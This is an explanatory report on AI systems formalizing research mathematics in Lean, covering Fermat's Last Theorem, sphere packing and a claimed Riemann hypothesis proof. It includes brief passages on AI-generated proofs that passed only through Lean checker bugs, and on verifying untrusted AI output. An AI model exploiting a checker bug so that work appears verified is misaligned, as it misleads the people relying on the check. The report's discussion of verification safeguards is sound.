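# Forecasts of Routine AI Formalization of Research Mathematics and Their Strategic Implications

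## What would count as routine AI formalization of research mathematics?

Formalizing mathematics means rewriting definitions, statements and proofs in a language that lets a computer check every inference. In autoformalization, an AI system does this, starting from ordinary mathematical text. Software for checking proofs has existed since the late 1960s, but formalizing one substantial theorem could take a team years. Mathematicians, AI researchers and forecasting platforms have long predicted when AI would take over this work. In 2026, AI systems formalized Fermat's Last Theorem and other very large proofs, which provided some evidence for judging those predictions. How accurate they were depends on what the forecasters meant, since "AI will routinely formalize research mathematics" can describe several quite different situations.

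### Published proofs and formal proofs

A proof in a journal is written for experts and leaves out whatever the author expects them to fill in. *Mathematical Rigor and Proof* (Hamami, 2019) quotes a classic treatise's view that mathematicians stop adding detail when they know from experience that translation into formal language would be only "an exercise of patience".

A formal proof includes every step. *The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) illustrates this with Walter Rudin's textbook proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, which fills two short paragraphs. Rudin writes the root as m/n, with m and n not both even, and derives that both are even. He does not explain why every fraction can be written this way, or why a whole number that is not 2k must be 2k + 1, because readers don't need the explanation, but a formal proof has to justify both. Kontorovich, with help from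 the AI system Claude, broke the argument into steps small enough for a computer to check, and the result was 140 lines long.

Those lines are in Lean, the most active of the proof assistants (programs in which people write and check formal proofs). Leonardo de Moura started it at Microsoft Research in 2013, originally to verify that software had no bugs. The user writes a proof line by line, and Lean accepts each line or reports an error. Most of Lean exists to make proofs easier to write, including "tactics", small programs that search for the proof of a step. Only the kernel decides whether a proof is valid. This small component checks each inference in the finished proof against the axioms and earlier results, so a clever or faulty tactic can waste time but should not get a false theorem accepted.

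Most formal proofs cite mathlib, Lean's shared library, instead of starting from the axioms. *Mathematics, AI, and Formalization* (Lee, 2026) puts the library at about 1.8 million lines from almost 600 contributors. Mathlib already contained a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, so one citation could have replaced Kontorovich's 140 lines. Where mathlib lacks the concepts a paper uses, someone has to formalize them first.

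Formalizers usually outline a long proof before filling in the details, writing `sorry` wherever a proof is still missing. The word invokes an axiom that can prove any statement, as a participant explains in the Lean community's Zulip chat archive (2024). A theorem that depends on an unproved lemma therefore still compiles. Users can also add their own axioms, for instance to assume a published theorem that nobody has formalized, and the result then holds only if the assumption does. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on. For a finished formalization, the list should contain nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

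The developers of Lean advise stricter checks for proofs from untrusted sources, including AI output that nobody has reviewed. A person writes the statement in a trusted file. A tool named comparator then builds the proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel or an independently written checker, and confirms that it proves that statement. The caution has some basis, because *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports at least three claimed proofs by the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that passed only because a bug in older versions of Lean bypassed the kernel's ordinary check.

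### A statement that compiles and says something else

None of these checks can tell whether the formal statement is the one the mathematician meant. Take Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes or, in a form that suits Lean, that beyond every natural number n there lies a prime p. Here are two attempts to state it:

```lean
theorem faithful   (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p
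theorem unfaithful (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, n < p → Nat.Prime p
```

The two statements differ in one symbol. In the faithful version, some p is both larger than n *and* prime. In the other, there is some p such that *if* p is larger than n, then p is prime. Choosing p = 0 proves this, because no natural number is smaller than 0, so the "if" part is false, and an implication with a false premise counts as true. The unfaithful theorem would hold even if there were no primes. Lean accepts a one-line proof of it, with no `sorry` and no added axiom.

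Experts make errors of this kind. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used collections of Lean problems and found 398 defects that they could certify mechanically. Some were theorems whose hypotheses contradict one another, so that anything follows from them. Kontorovich describes a subtler error. A contest problem may ask which integers have some property, and a careless translator will write "there is a set S equal to the set of integers with that property". That statement is true for any property, since every set equals itself.

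Other mistakes come from Lean's conventions. Every operation has to return a value, so in the natural numbers 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. This is often harmless. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) points out that *n*² − 1 is safe for odd *n*, because *n*² is then at least 1. But *n*/*n* = 1 is false in Lean at *n* = 0, so it needs the hypothesis 0 < *n*. *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (2025) uses that example to argue that the danger is limited, because the kernel checks how these artificial values are used inside a proof, and they can mislead a reader only when they appear in the theorem's *statement*. Fermat's Last Theorem avoids the problem because stating it requires only addition, powers and non-equality.

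Checking the proof is mechanical, however long the proof is. Checking the statement takes a person (or another AI system) who understands both the mathematics and Lean, and who reads the statement together with every definition behind it. This takes more work as the definitions get deeper. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem needs few definitions, while a typical theorem of modern geometry rests on many layers of them. Even a valid proof of a faithful statement doesn't show that the argument in the accompanying paper is correct, because the formal proof may follow a different argument. In October 2026, the Indian Express reported on a preprint which argued that this had happened with the Lean proof for OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow.

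### Two measures of the burden

N. G. de Bruijn, writing about the early proof language Automath, noticed that formal text was longer than careful ordinary text by a roughly constant factor, "something like 10 or 20". Wiedijk's *The De Bruijn Factor* defines this factor exactly, as the compressed size of the formalization divided by the compressed size of the informal text's TeX source. Compression reduces the effect of long names and blank space. Edmund Landau's textbook on the foundations of arithmetic compresses to 42 kilobytes and its Automath version to 155, which gives a de Bruijn factor of about 3.7.

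Further measurements on the web page *The "de Bruijn factor"* range from 0.44 to 8.8 and cluster around four, apparently because people choose texts that suit their system. A participant in the Lean Zulip chat archive (2020) measured one short proof at 5,931 bytes in Lean and 1,159 bytes in its informal version, a factor of 5.1. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), suspects that the factor is very large in complexity theory. A commenter on his post gave a figure of around 1,000 for three formalizations about Turing machines, written with the help of language models.

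The cost ratio is the effort of formalizing a proof divided by the effort of writing it up informally. Suppose a ten-page proof took its author two working weeks to write up. In 2008 Thomas Hales put the standard rate for formalizing a textbook at one week per page. At that rate the proof would take ten weeks to formalize, a cost ratio of 5. In 2014 Jeremy Avigad and John Harrison thought that an expert in ideal conditions could formalize half a page to a page a day. The proof would then take ten to twenty days, a ratio between 1 and 2. In the Scientific American interview *AI Will Become Mathematicians’ ‘Co-Pilot’*, Terence Tao put the ratio at about ten and said it would fall to two and, with AI, perhaps below one. At that point a mathematician would explain the proof to a machine and get back both the paper and the Lean file.

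The length of a formal proof is a poor guide to the effort of writing it. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein 2025), which also quotes the two older rates, reports that the formal proofs for four papers took Bernstein a few weeks per paper, although one of them runs to 9,951 lines. The rest of the work on the four papers took about a year. That year includes finding the theorems, so the figures show that formalization added modestly to the research time, but they don't give a cost ratio in the strict sense. AI further weakens the link between length and effort, because a machine can write many lines without taking any of the author's time. Wiedijk once proposed that mathematicians would adopt proof checkers in earnest when the de Bruijn factor fell below some threshold. If such a threshold exists, it now more plausibly applies to the cost ratio.

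### Formalizing, discovering, surpassing

Forecasts about AI and mathematics often conflate three achievements: formalizing a proof that people already have, finding a proof that nobody had, and becoming better than every human mathematician. Kontorovich calls autoformalization a "much more modest goal" than proving new theorems, and in practice the two are sometimes done separately. Lee recounts that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found the argument that solved problem 728 from Paul Erdős's list, and a different system, Aristotle, translated it into Lean. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level with proofs in ordinary language, while Aristotle and Seed-Prover reached it with proofs in Lean.

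The boundary is a little blurred, since whoever formalizes a paper must prove everything that its author skipped. Shafto, who manages a program on AI and mathematics at DARPA, the American defense research agency, gives an example in *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*. One theorem took 39 formal definitions and lemmas, though the whole paper had only 19. Still, filling a gap that an expert would call obvious is very different from settling an open question.

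The interview with Tao shows how the third achievement gets mixed into discussions of formalization. Tao and his interviewer had been discussing how soon formalization would take less effort. Minutes later, the interviewer reported that Christian Szegedy and Tony Wu, co-founders of xAI, expected mathematics to be "solved" in two to three years in the way that chess is, with machines better than any human at finding proofs. Tao thought their time frame "maybe a little bit aggressive". The forecast about formalization is separate and could come true on time even if the one about finding proofs failed.

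### A ladder of milestones

Formalization itself has rungs, and each asks for something that the one below does not.

1. *Help with single lemmas.* A person has written the outline and the AI system fills in one `sorry`. In May 2025 Kontorovich tried AlphaProof, a prover from Google DeepMind, on a step about the Riemann zeta function that a mathematician would call immediate. It found a long, barely comprehensible proof, which Lean accepted. By June 2026, according to the secondary account *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026), AI was completing almost every task of this size in one of Tao's projects within hours.

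2. *A showcase theorem with expert steering.* Someone picks a famous proof, and experts plan the route or step in along the way. In September 2025 an AI agent named Gauss formalized a strong form of the prime number theorem after a mathematician had broken the argument into steps. Fermat's Last Theorem is the most prominent showcase so far.

3. *A whole paper, unattended.* The paper goes in as its authors wrote it, with no blueprint (a detailed plan that splits the proof into small steps), and a complete formalization comes out.

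4. *Most new papers, at a cost authors would pay.* Success no longer depends on a lucky choice of paper or on a laboratory's budget.

5. *The existing literature.* Here the library is as much of an obstacle as the proofs. Min, He and colleagues (2026) note that the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing is a single statement, yet its formalization took 11 years of building a web of definitions and supporting lemmas.

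Kontorovich uses a simple growth model to explain the difficulty with the top rung. If mathematics grows exponentially at rate δ and formal libraries grow at rate ε, the formalized share of mathematics changes in proportion to e^((ε − δ)t), so it shrinks while δ is larger than ε. As far as he could tell in September 2025, δ was larger. He looks to AI because he thinks human labor could not reverse that.

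### Five tests of "routine"

The word "routine" fits the rung of most new papers. A claim to have reached it should pass five tests.

The first criterion is autonomy. Kontorovich's proposal, which he calls "quasi-autoformalization", would fail it by design because a mathematician stays at hand to redirect the AI agents whenever a hint would save time. This is sensible, but output is limited by the supply of mathematicians willing to redirect the agents.

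The time and money that formalization takes have to be measured against what an ordinary author would spend. Tao said he could formalize one of his own results, but it would take a month of his time, so he did not. A computing bill can deter an author just as much.

Fidelity means that the formal statement has the same meaning as the original. For formalization to be routine, fidelity has to hold without a Lean expert rereading every definition, or the expert becomes the bottleneck. A formal statement can compile without being faithful. *AIProver* (2026) warns its agents that a statement that compiles over the wrong kind of number is not a faithful formalization, and *FormalRx* (2026) generates statements that compile but are wrong, to use as negative examples.

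Whether formalization counts as routine also depends on the field. A system that reliably formalizes combinatorics but rarely succeeds in algebraic geometry has made formalization routine only for combinatorialists. Bernstein did not formalize two further papers because extending a library to cover their background would have taken a few months each. In 2025, Kontorovich could not even formally state most of the theorems that interested him.

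The last test is reusability. Lee helps maintain a formalization of the optimal sphere packing in eight dimensions, a project that aims for code others can maintain and move into mathlib, not just code without `sorry`. He says AI systems sped up the work but often wrote "messy" code that people then had to refine. Reuse also depends on shared definitions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe two ways of defining a "perfect set" that are interchangeable on paper. In Lean, someone has to prove them equivalent before a result about one applies to the other. If every paper were formalized with its own definitions, each result could be verified, but nobody could easily build on them.

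A forecast date means little unless it specifies a level of formalization. In October 2026 Hales, whose formal proof of the Kepler conjecture had taken about 20 work-years, wrote that autoformalization "has become a practical reality in 2026", as The Indian Express reported. Someone who had predicted 2026 for a showcase theorem can cite that sentence as a success, and so can someone who had predicted it for most new papers, though they would need much more evidence. Two forecasters whose dates are ten years apart may agree completely if one is thinking of single lemmas and the other of the whole literature. The level also affects the stakes, since help with lemmas saves time for the few people who already write Lean, whereas formalization of most new papers would relieve referees of checking whether proofs are correct.

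## What research mathematics has AI formalized so far?

Until 2025, formalizing a research result took a team of people. In one of the best-known projects, Johan Commelin led a team that used Lean to check a proof that Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, was not quite sure of. They found that it needed only minor corrections. In slides from June 2026, the Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, notes that the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, with Lean as a guide. Floris van Doorn's project on Carleson's theorem, a hard result about Fourier series, followed in August 2025, according to the Lean FRO's list of milestones.

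The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes one such project. Kontorovich wrote a blueprint for formalizing the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer as numbers get larger. Software engineers with a few free hours on a weekend each took on one of the blueprint's goals, and the work advanced "slowly but surely". In September 2025 the AI agent Gauss took over this kind of work, but not the planning, for a strong form of the same theorem.

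### Textbooks and sphere packings

Smaller successes followed within weeks. The Lean FRO's list for October 2025 includes a "vibe-coded" Lean proof resolving Erdős problem 707, in which a chatbot wrote the code. In January 2026 Josef Urban, a researcher in automated reasoning, reported 130,000 lines of formal topology from a two-week run, and by April another group had formalized a textbook automatically. Textbook mathematics is easier to formalize than research because textbook authors explain more and the results are settled. But in these runs AI systems went from formalizing single lemmas to formalizing long, connected texts.

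In early 2026, AI helped complete the formalization of research proofs on sphere packing. Maryna Viazovska had proved which arrangement of equal spheres is densest in dimension 8, and later, with colleagues, in dimension 24. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* recounts that she and Sidharth Hariharan launched a formalization project in 2024. Their team wrote a detailed blueprint for dimension 8 and had translated part of it when Gauss, an AI system developed by the startup Math, Inc., took over intermediate steps. Gauss completed this last stretch of the dimension 8 project in five days. The dimension 24 formalization, which is over 200,000 lines long, took two weeks.

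### Two counterexamples in the summer of 2026

The next cases involved proofs that AI systems had found. Much of what outsiders know about them comes from Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who has spent nine years urging mathematicians to use proof assistants. His Xena Project blog post, *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, describes how the first one reached him.

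In May 2026 ChatGPT generated a paper with a counterexample to a conjecture of Erdős. Buzzard asked whether anyone had formalized it, and nobody had. Less than a week later, on 26 May, the Fields medallist Michael Freedman of Logical Intelligence wrote to Buzzard that the company's system had formalized the entire paper. Buzzard and his postdoc Thomas Browning found that the code proved the counterexample only on the assumption that a deep theorem of number theory holds. The paper had cited this theorem without proving it, as is normal, but the theorem's proof takes more than 100 pages and uses large parts of global class field theory, an early twentieth-century subject for which nobody has found short proofs. Buzzard had helped run a summer school on formalizing class field theory in 2025. A year later his group had nearly finished the easier, "local" half, and the global half had seemed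 to him "a fantasy".

On 26 June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had guided the company's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a complete formalization that assumed nothing beyond the axioms. Sol had written 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, while Mathlib had taken nine years to reach 2.3 million lines by Buzzard's count. Buzzard ran the code in a sandbox and confirmed that it contained proofs of hard theorems in global class field theory, in code that was "sometimes horrible, although sometimes decent".

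These two formalizations of the same paper came a month apart. Logical Intelligence formalized the paper's argument but assumed the results it cites. Sol formalized those results too, which required far more mathematics than the paper contains, although both projects could be described as "AI formalizes the Erdős counterexample".

The other counterexample was much smaller. In an ordinary group with *n* elements, combining any element with itself *n* times gives the identity. About sixty years ago Alexander Grothendieck asked whether the same holds for group schemes, which are geometric analogues of groups. On 11 July a mathematician wrote to Buzzard that Sol had found a group scheme of order 4 for which it fails, and attached a 12-page document. Buzzard replied that he did not read informal mathematics written by AI and asked for a full formalization. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line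 formalization from Anthropic's model Claude Fable.

He needed less than five minutes to satisfy himself that the result was right. He looked through the file for harmful commands, checked that the theorem was stated correctly, and compiled it on his laptop. This was quick because the statement used only concepts that mathlib already defines, so he had no new definitions to vet.

### Fermat's Last Theorem: the argument to be formalized

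Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive integers *a*, *b*, *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages that depend on a large earlier literature. A decade later, the Dutch computer scientist Jan Bergstra proposed formalizing it. In 2024, Buzzard began a five-year project at Imperial College to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s, which it would assume for the time being. The theorem was also the last one without a formal proof on Wiedijk's list of 100 challenges.

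Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* sets out the route that its model took, which follows a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. The argument runs by contradiction:

1. Suppose that *a*ᵖ + *b*ᵖ = *c*ᵖ for some prime *p*. From these numbers one builds the Frey curve, *y*² = *x*(*x* − *a*ᵖ)(*x* + *b*ᵖ), which is an elliptic curve with very odd properties.
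2. Work of Barry Mazur shows that a certain set of symmetries attached to the curve, its "mod *p* representation", cannot be broken into simpler parts.
3. Wiles's argument shows that the curve is modular, which means that it corresponds to a modular form, a function with an extreme degree of symmetry. This part starts from a theorem of Langlands and Tunnell about the prime 3, switches to the prime 5 where 3 will not do, and then needs a "modularity lifting" step, the core of Wiles's work with Taylor.
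4. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then yields a modular form of weight 2 and level 2. No such form exists, so the original *a*, *b* and *c* cannot exist either.

Each of these results depends on theory that mathlib did not have. The system had to define modular curves, their Jacobians, Hecke algebras and much else before it could state the intermediate theorems.

### Why the first attempts failed, and what Prove2Me changed

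In Anthropic's first attempts, several Claude agents worked together. Anthropic's announcement says they had some early success but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. Their work makes up about 7 percent of the finished proof, excluding boilerplate.

The attempt that succeeded used a new harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a division of labor. The harness was built on Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, a researcher at Anthropic, had designed with his group at Columbia University. Prove2Me stores the plan of the proof as a graph outside the agents' context. Each node, or "card", holds one theorem statement, and arrows run from each theorem to those its proof uses. An agent with no memory of earlier work can read the graph to see which statements are still unproved and what depends on them.

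The platform also stores statements and proofs in separate files. If theorem A follows from B and C, an agent can prove A as soon as B and C have been stated, while other agents are still proving B and C. Lean checks the proof of A against the two statements alone, so it does not recompile thousands of proofs whenever one of them changes. Each card also has a description in ordinary language so that agents can search for lemmas that have already been proved.

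The weakness of this approach is that if B is false as stated, a proof of A may be useless, and an agent may spend days trying to prove B. Other agents therefore usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it. They caught several false statements early, but they also made mistakes. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma because it had argued a case instead of computing it. A second agent computed the case and found a counterexample.

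### From 7 to 17 August

The run started in the early hours of 7 August 2026, with dozens of agents. By the second day they had proved about 2,100 theorems, including one case of Mazur's theorem on torsion points and the switch between the primes 3 and 5. On the morning of 11 August, the agents estimated in their shared plan that the remaining work on Mazur's part of the argument would take one to three weeks, but they finished it at about 9:40 that evening. On 14 August they proved the central step of Ribet's theorem, and on the morning of 17 August they proved the case of the Langlands–Tunnell theorem required for the proof.

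At 10:00 that night an agent proved the last open statement. Within seconds the platform updated the results that depended on it, including Ribet's theorem and the lifting step, and marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved. The final tree contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, so the agents wrote about as many lines per day as Sol had written in its three weeks on the Erdős counterexample.

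The agents' estimates of difficulty were often far too high. On the tenth day, one agent received a step in the Langlands–Tunnell part that another had labelled "weeks", and finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes. It explained that a proof it had written earlier already contained most of the hard mathematics. The labels presumably reflect how long such work takes human formalizers, since the agents had little other experience to base them on.

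According to Anthropic, people contributed little to the mathematics. They wrote the one-line statement of the goal theorem and no other Lean. Peng occasionally sent instructions such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority", and others offered encouragement. These instructions concern the order of work, and a project manager with some knowledge of number theory could have given them. Outsiders can recompile the proof, but they must rely on Anthropic for the claims that the August run took eleven days and needed so little help.

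Claude's proof builds on mathlib, and 106 of the proof's files are adapted, with credit, from Buzzard's project and an older formalization called flt-regular. The opening reduction follows the blueprint of Buzzard's team. Buzzard explains in the Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) that the new argument covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards. In flt-regular, Best, Birkbeck, Brasca and Rodriguez had already dealt with all odd "regular" primes. The smallest prime that is not regular is 37, so flt-regular covers all the odd primes below 17.

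### Who checked the Fermat proof

Prove2Me checks one card at a time, so marking a theorem as proved does not establish that all the cards fit together or that no chain of theorems is circular. One of the agents pointed this out to the excited staff 25 minutes after the last proof passed, and proposed the wording "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform. A day later it built the whole tree as a single Lean project, set to fail if the final theorem depended on a `sorry` or on any axiom beyond Lean's usual three. Anthropic then ran comparator and replayed everything through Lean's kernel. It also ran nanoda, a second kernel that other programmers wrote from scratch in Rust, with small patches for speed. Nanoda accepted every declaration.

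Buzzard repeated part of this by compiling the code and running comparator on a large machine that Anthropic gave him access to, and he reports that "it checks out". As far as he understands it, the formalization faithfully follows the early literature and adds nothing to it. He was already 99.9 percent sure of Fermat's Last Theorem, so he thinks mathematicians learn essentially nothing about the theorem from the result, but a good deal about autoformalization.

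There is little doubt about the final statement, since the build derives mathlib's own version of it. The intermediate theorems deserve more caution, because Claude proved the results of Mazur, Ribet, Wiles, and Langlands and Tunnell only in the special cases that the argument uses. This can't weaken the final result, but the documentation warns against citing any of these proofs as a formalization of the general theorem.

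### What the 13 million lines consist of

The proof's line count, five or six times that of mathlib, overstates how much mathematics it contains. About 2.5 million of the lines are generated boilerplate. Two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude how its work compared with the human project. Claude reported that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are verbatim copies of declarations found elsewhere in the tree, and that one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. It attributed the duplication to agents proving each card in isolation, which also let them work in parallel.

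The code is also fragile. When the team moved it to a newer version of Lean, 19 percent of the proof files needed individual repairs. A clean build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores. Anthropic removed the comments from the published files because the agents had mixed mathematics with bookkeeping in them. Claude concluded that the proof would fail most of mathlib's entry rules and could at best serve as a worked reference for people writing the same material properly.

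### What the run cost

Anthropic gives one figure that bears on cost: the agents produced about six billion output tokens, the word fragments in which a language model writes. That is roughly 460 tokens for each line of the proof and 200,000 for each theorem in the final tree. The model was an internal one, "roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1", and Anthropic has not said what the run cost. An estimate therefore has to assume a price. Six billion tokens are 6,000 lots of a million, so:

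| Assumed price per million output tokens | Cost of the output |
|---|---|
| $25 | $150,000 |
| $50 | $300,000 |
| $100 | $600,000 |

These sums are a lower bound at each price. They exclude the input, everything the agents read, and agents that work for days on a shared project usually read much more than they write. They also exclude the failed attempts, the machines that compiled the proofs, staff salaries, and the development of the model and Prove2Me.

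Buzzard's grant is £1 million over five years, and he wonders whether Anthropic spent more. Output tokens alone would cost that much only at about £167 per million tokens. Including input tokens and machines, the total could plausibly be above or below £1 million. The two budgets are also for different things, since Buzzard had promised his funder less than a full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but had also promised a stream of contributions to mathlib and a document in which people can explore the modern proof, neither of which Anthropic's run delivered.

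A smaller experiment gives a better idea of what an ordinary mathematician could afford. Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions and had the agents collaborate through Prove2Me to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents finished in three days. The theorem dates from the 1930s and textbooks explain it well, so formalizing a new paper might cost more.

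### Formal proofs of new results

In late summer, formal proofs began to accompany the AI companies' claims of new mathematics. In August, Claude was asked to work on the Riemann hypothesis and instead found a lesser result about the zeros of the zeta function. Anthropic reports that two staff mathematicians studied the argument while Claude and a third employee produced a Lean version that passes comparator. On 8 September, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and, according to Computational Complexity, had put its results fully into Lean. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, had released three results on related equations of fluid flow. They believed they had a fourth but held the paper back because its Lean verification had not finished.

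### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website. It claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The zeta function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If true, this would tightly limit how much the number of primes below a given number can differ from its expected value.

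The note only sketches the mathematics. According to the summary in Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026), the argument descends from a method that Stepanov used for a simpler analogue of the problem. That method uses polynomials that vanish to high order at many points. Ordinary integers have no obvious counterpart to this, and Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of imitating it through a long chain of "theta lifts", which carry functions from one group of symmetries to another. The note dates the work from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

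Alpöge released the proof as Lean code instead of a paper. The code has 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. Unlike in all the earlier cases, the public has no ordinary mathematical text to compare with the code, so readers can check whether the formal proof proves the right statement but not whether it follows the original argument. The release is an impressive demonstration of what AI can prove in Lean, but it is weak evidence about whether AI can formalize what mathematicians write.

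One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' statement *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, an organization that supports Mathlib, endorsed the statement.

The first is the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which Mathlib already contained. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it before anyone had a proof to defend. In this statement, every complex number *s* with ζ(*s*) = 0, other than the negative even integers and 1, has real part 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function is undefined there, but Lean still has to assign it a value.

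Dozens of people reported compiling the code without errors and getting the same exported proof, a plain file that lists every logical step and cannot run commands on a computer.

Third, the theorem at the end of the code is the one in mathlib. Volunteers wrote a file that contains only the statement and imports only mathlib, and two separate tools confirmed that the theorem matches that statement.

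Finally, several programs checked the exported proof, including Lean's own kernel and two other checkers, con-leche and con-ron. The latter two each come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false theorem. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that kernels written in different programming languages are unlikely to share a bug. The extra checks mattered here because the archive was written for Lean 4.33.1, and Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) had shown in September that a bug in stable versions up to that one could make Lean display a bogus proof as checked.

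Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and published the details in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). He put the files and their digital fingerprints online so that others could repeat the checks. Nanoda accepted the full proof after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche accepted its 1,468,418 declarations in just over three minutes. None of the programs found an error, though older copies of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. Another checker, lean4lean, ran out of its allotted steps on five files but passed them when Sutherland raised the limit.

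The accounts disagree about whether Lean's official kernel had finished checking the exported proof. The joint statement of 21 November lists it among the programs that had done so. Maier says that the next morning its run over the whole export was still going, as was part of the comparator run that Buzzard was waiting for. By then the official kernel had replayed and accepted every file separately, and several other kernels had accepted the full export, so the disagreement concerns one additional check of the same material.

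Alpöge also claims a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The joint statement certifies only the classical hypothesis. Sutherland also checked four further theorems that cover the generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, but not for the wider families of functions that mathematicians often include in the generalized hypothesis.

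Understanding has lagged behind verification. Alpöge admits he has not mastered large parts of the argument. Early reports said he and Claude had drafted a prose version of more than 250,000 pages. That figure may be unreliable, because *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reported in December that he had apologized for a joke about it. In the same article, the Fields medallist James Maynard called himself "super excited" about the solution, though AI's role in finding it left him a little dissatisfied.

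The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided by then whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". According to *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), from the Hong Kong site unwire.hk, the rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. The site also reports that Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has posted a draft exposition to help his colleagues follow the methods. He is turning a finished Lean proof into an explanation that people can read, the reverse of the work on sphere packing and Fermat's Last Theorem.

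## Is formalizing a new paper routine yet?

Formalizing a new paper is close to routine in autonomy and cost, but falls short in fidelity, coverage of fields and reusability. Ordinary papers are a better test of this than Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, which had an AI company's resources behind them. During 2026, several research groups tried AI systems on ordinary papers. In a field with a good formal library, these systems can now turn a paper into compiling Lean code almost unattended, at a price many authors could afford. But the most careful audit found that the system it examined had misstated about one item in 23, so someone who reads Lean still has to check the work. In much of mathematics, Lean also lacks the definitions needed to state the theorems.

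The audit comes from *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its system takes a paper as a PDF, lists the definitions, lemmas and theorems, and records which depend on which. For each item, one AI agent writes a formal statement, a second checks it against the source, and a third repairs any mismatch. Other agents then plan and write the proofs. The system ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra and formalized 20 papers on mathematical optimization published between 1983 and 2024. All 20 projects compiled without a `sorry`.

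In *Beyond the Library*, Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026) tried to formalize only the main theorems of five papers from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and two manuscripts by OpenAI. Their system, Theo, ran mostly on Claude Opus 4.8. It first defines the concepts that mathlib lacks, then tests each definition by trying to prove familiar facts about the concept, much as programmers write unit tests. If Theo can't prove a familiar fact, the definition is probably wrong.

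In number theory, *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) formalized seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems, which took 258 lemmas and theorems in all. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) worked through 24 papers on economics and computation and finished formalizing 20, 14 of them Garg's own.

| Study | What the system formalized | Human help | Cost | Check on fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
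| Bai and colleagues | 20 whole papers, 494 items | a supporting library, prepared beforehand | about 111 million tokens per paper | two experts compared each paper with its Lean version |
| Soltani Moakhar and colleagues | main theorems of 7 papers | an expert could steer; cited results could serve as axioms | $438 to $4,527 per paper at list prices | AI judges, then human experts |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7 theorems from 2 papers | people chose and stated the targets | $189 to $624 per run at list prices | an AI reviewer and seven automatic checks |
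| Garg | 20 papers fully, 4 partly | the researcher starts the agent and reviews statements | about a week's quota of a $200-a-month plan per paper | an AI judge and a dashboard for human reviewers |

The teams chose the papers themselves, presumably favoring ones they thought might work, so their success rates are weak evidence of how often formalization would succeed on a randomly chosen paper.

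### What the runs leave to people

Bai and colleagues describe their 20 projects as automatically generated, but they prepared a library first. They used another AI system to formalize part of a convex analysis textbook and added results from existing Lean projects. The library has 48,005 lines in 61 modules, and each paper imports about eight modules on average. The papers also resemble one another, since one mathematician, Hedy Attouch, co-wrote nine of the 20. Preparing a library for such similar papers makes sense, and a community could do it once for everybody. An author in a field without one would have a much harder time.

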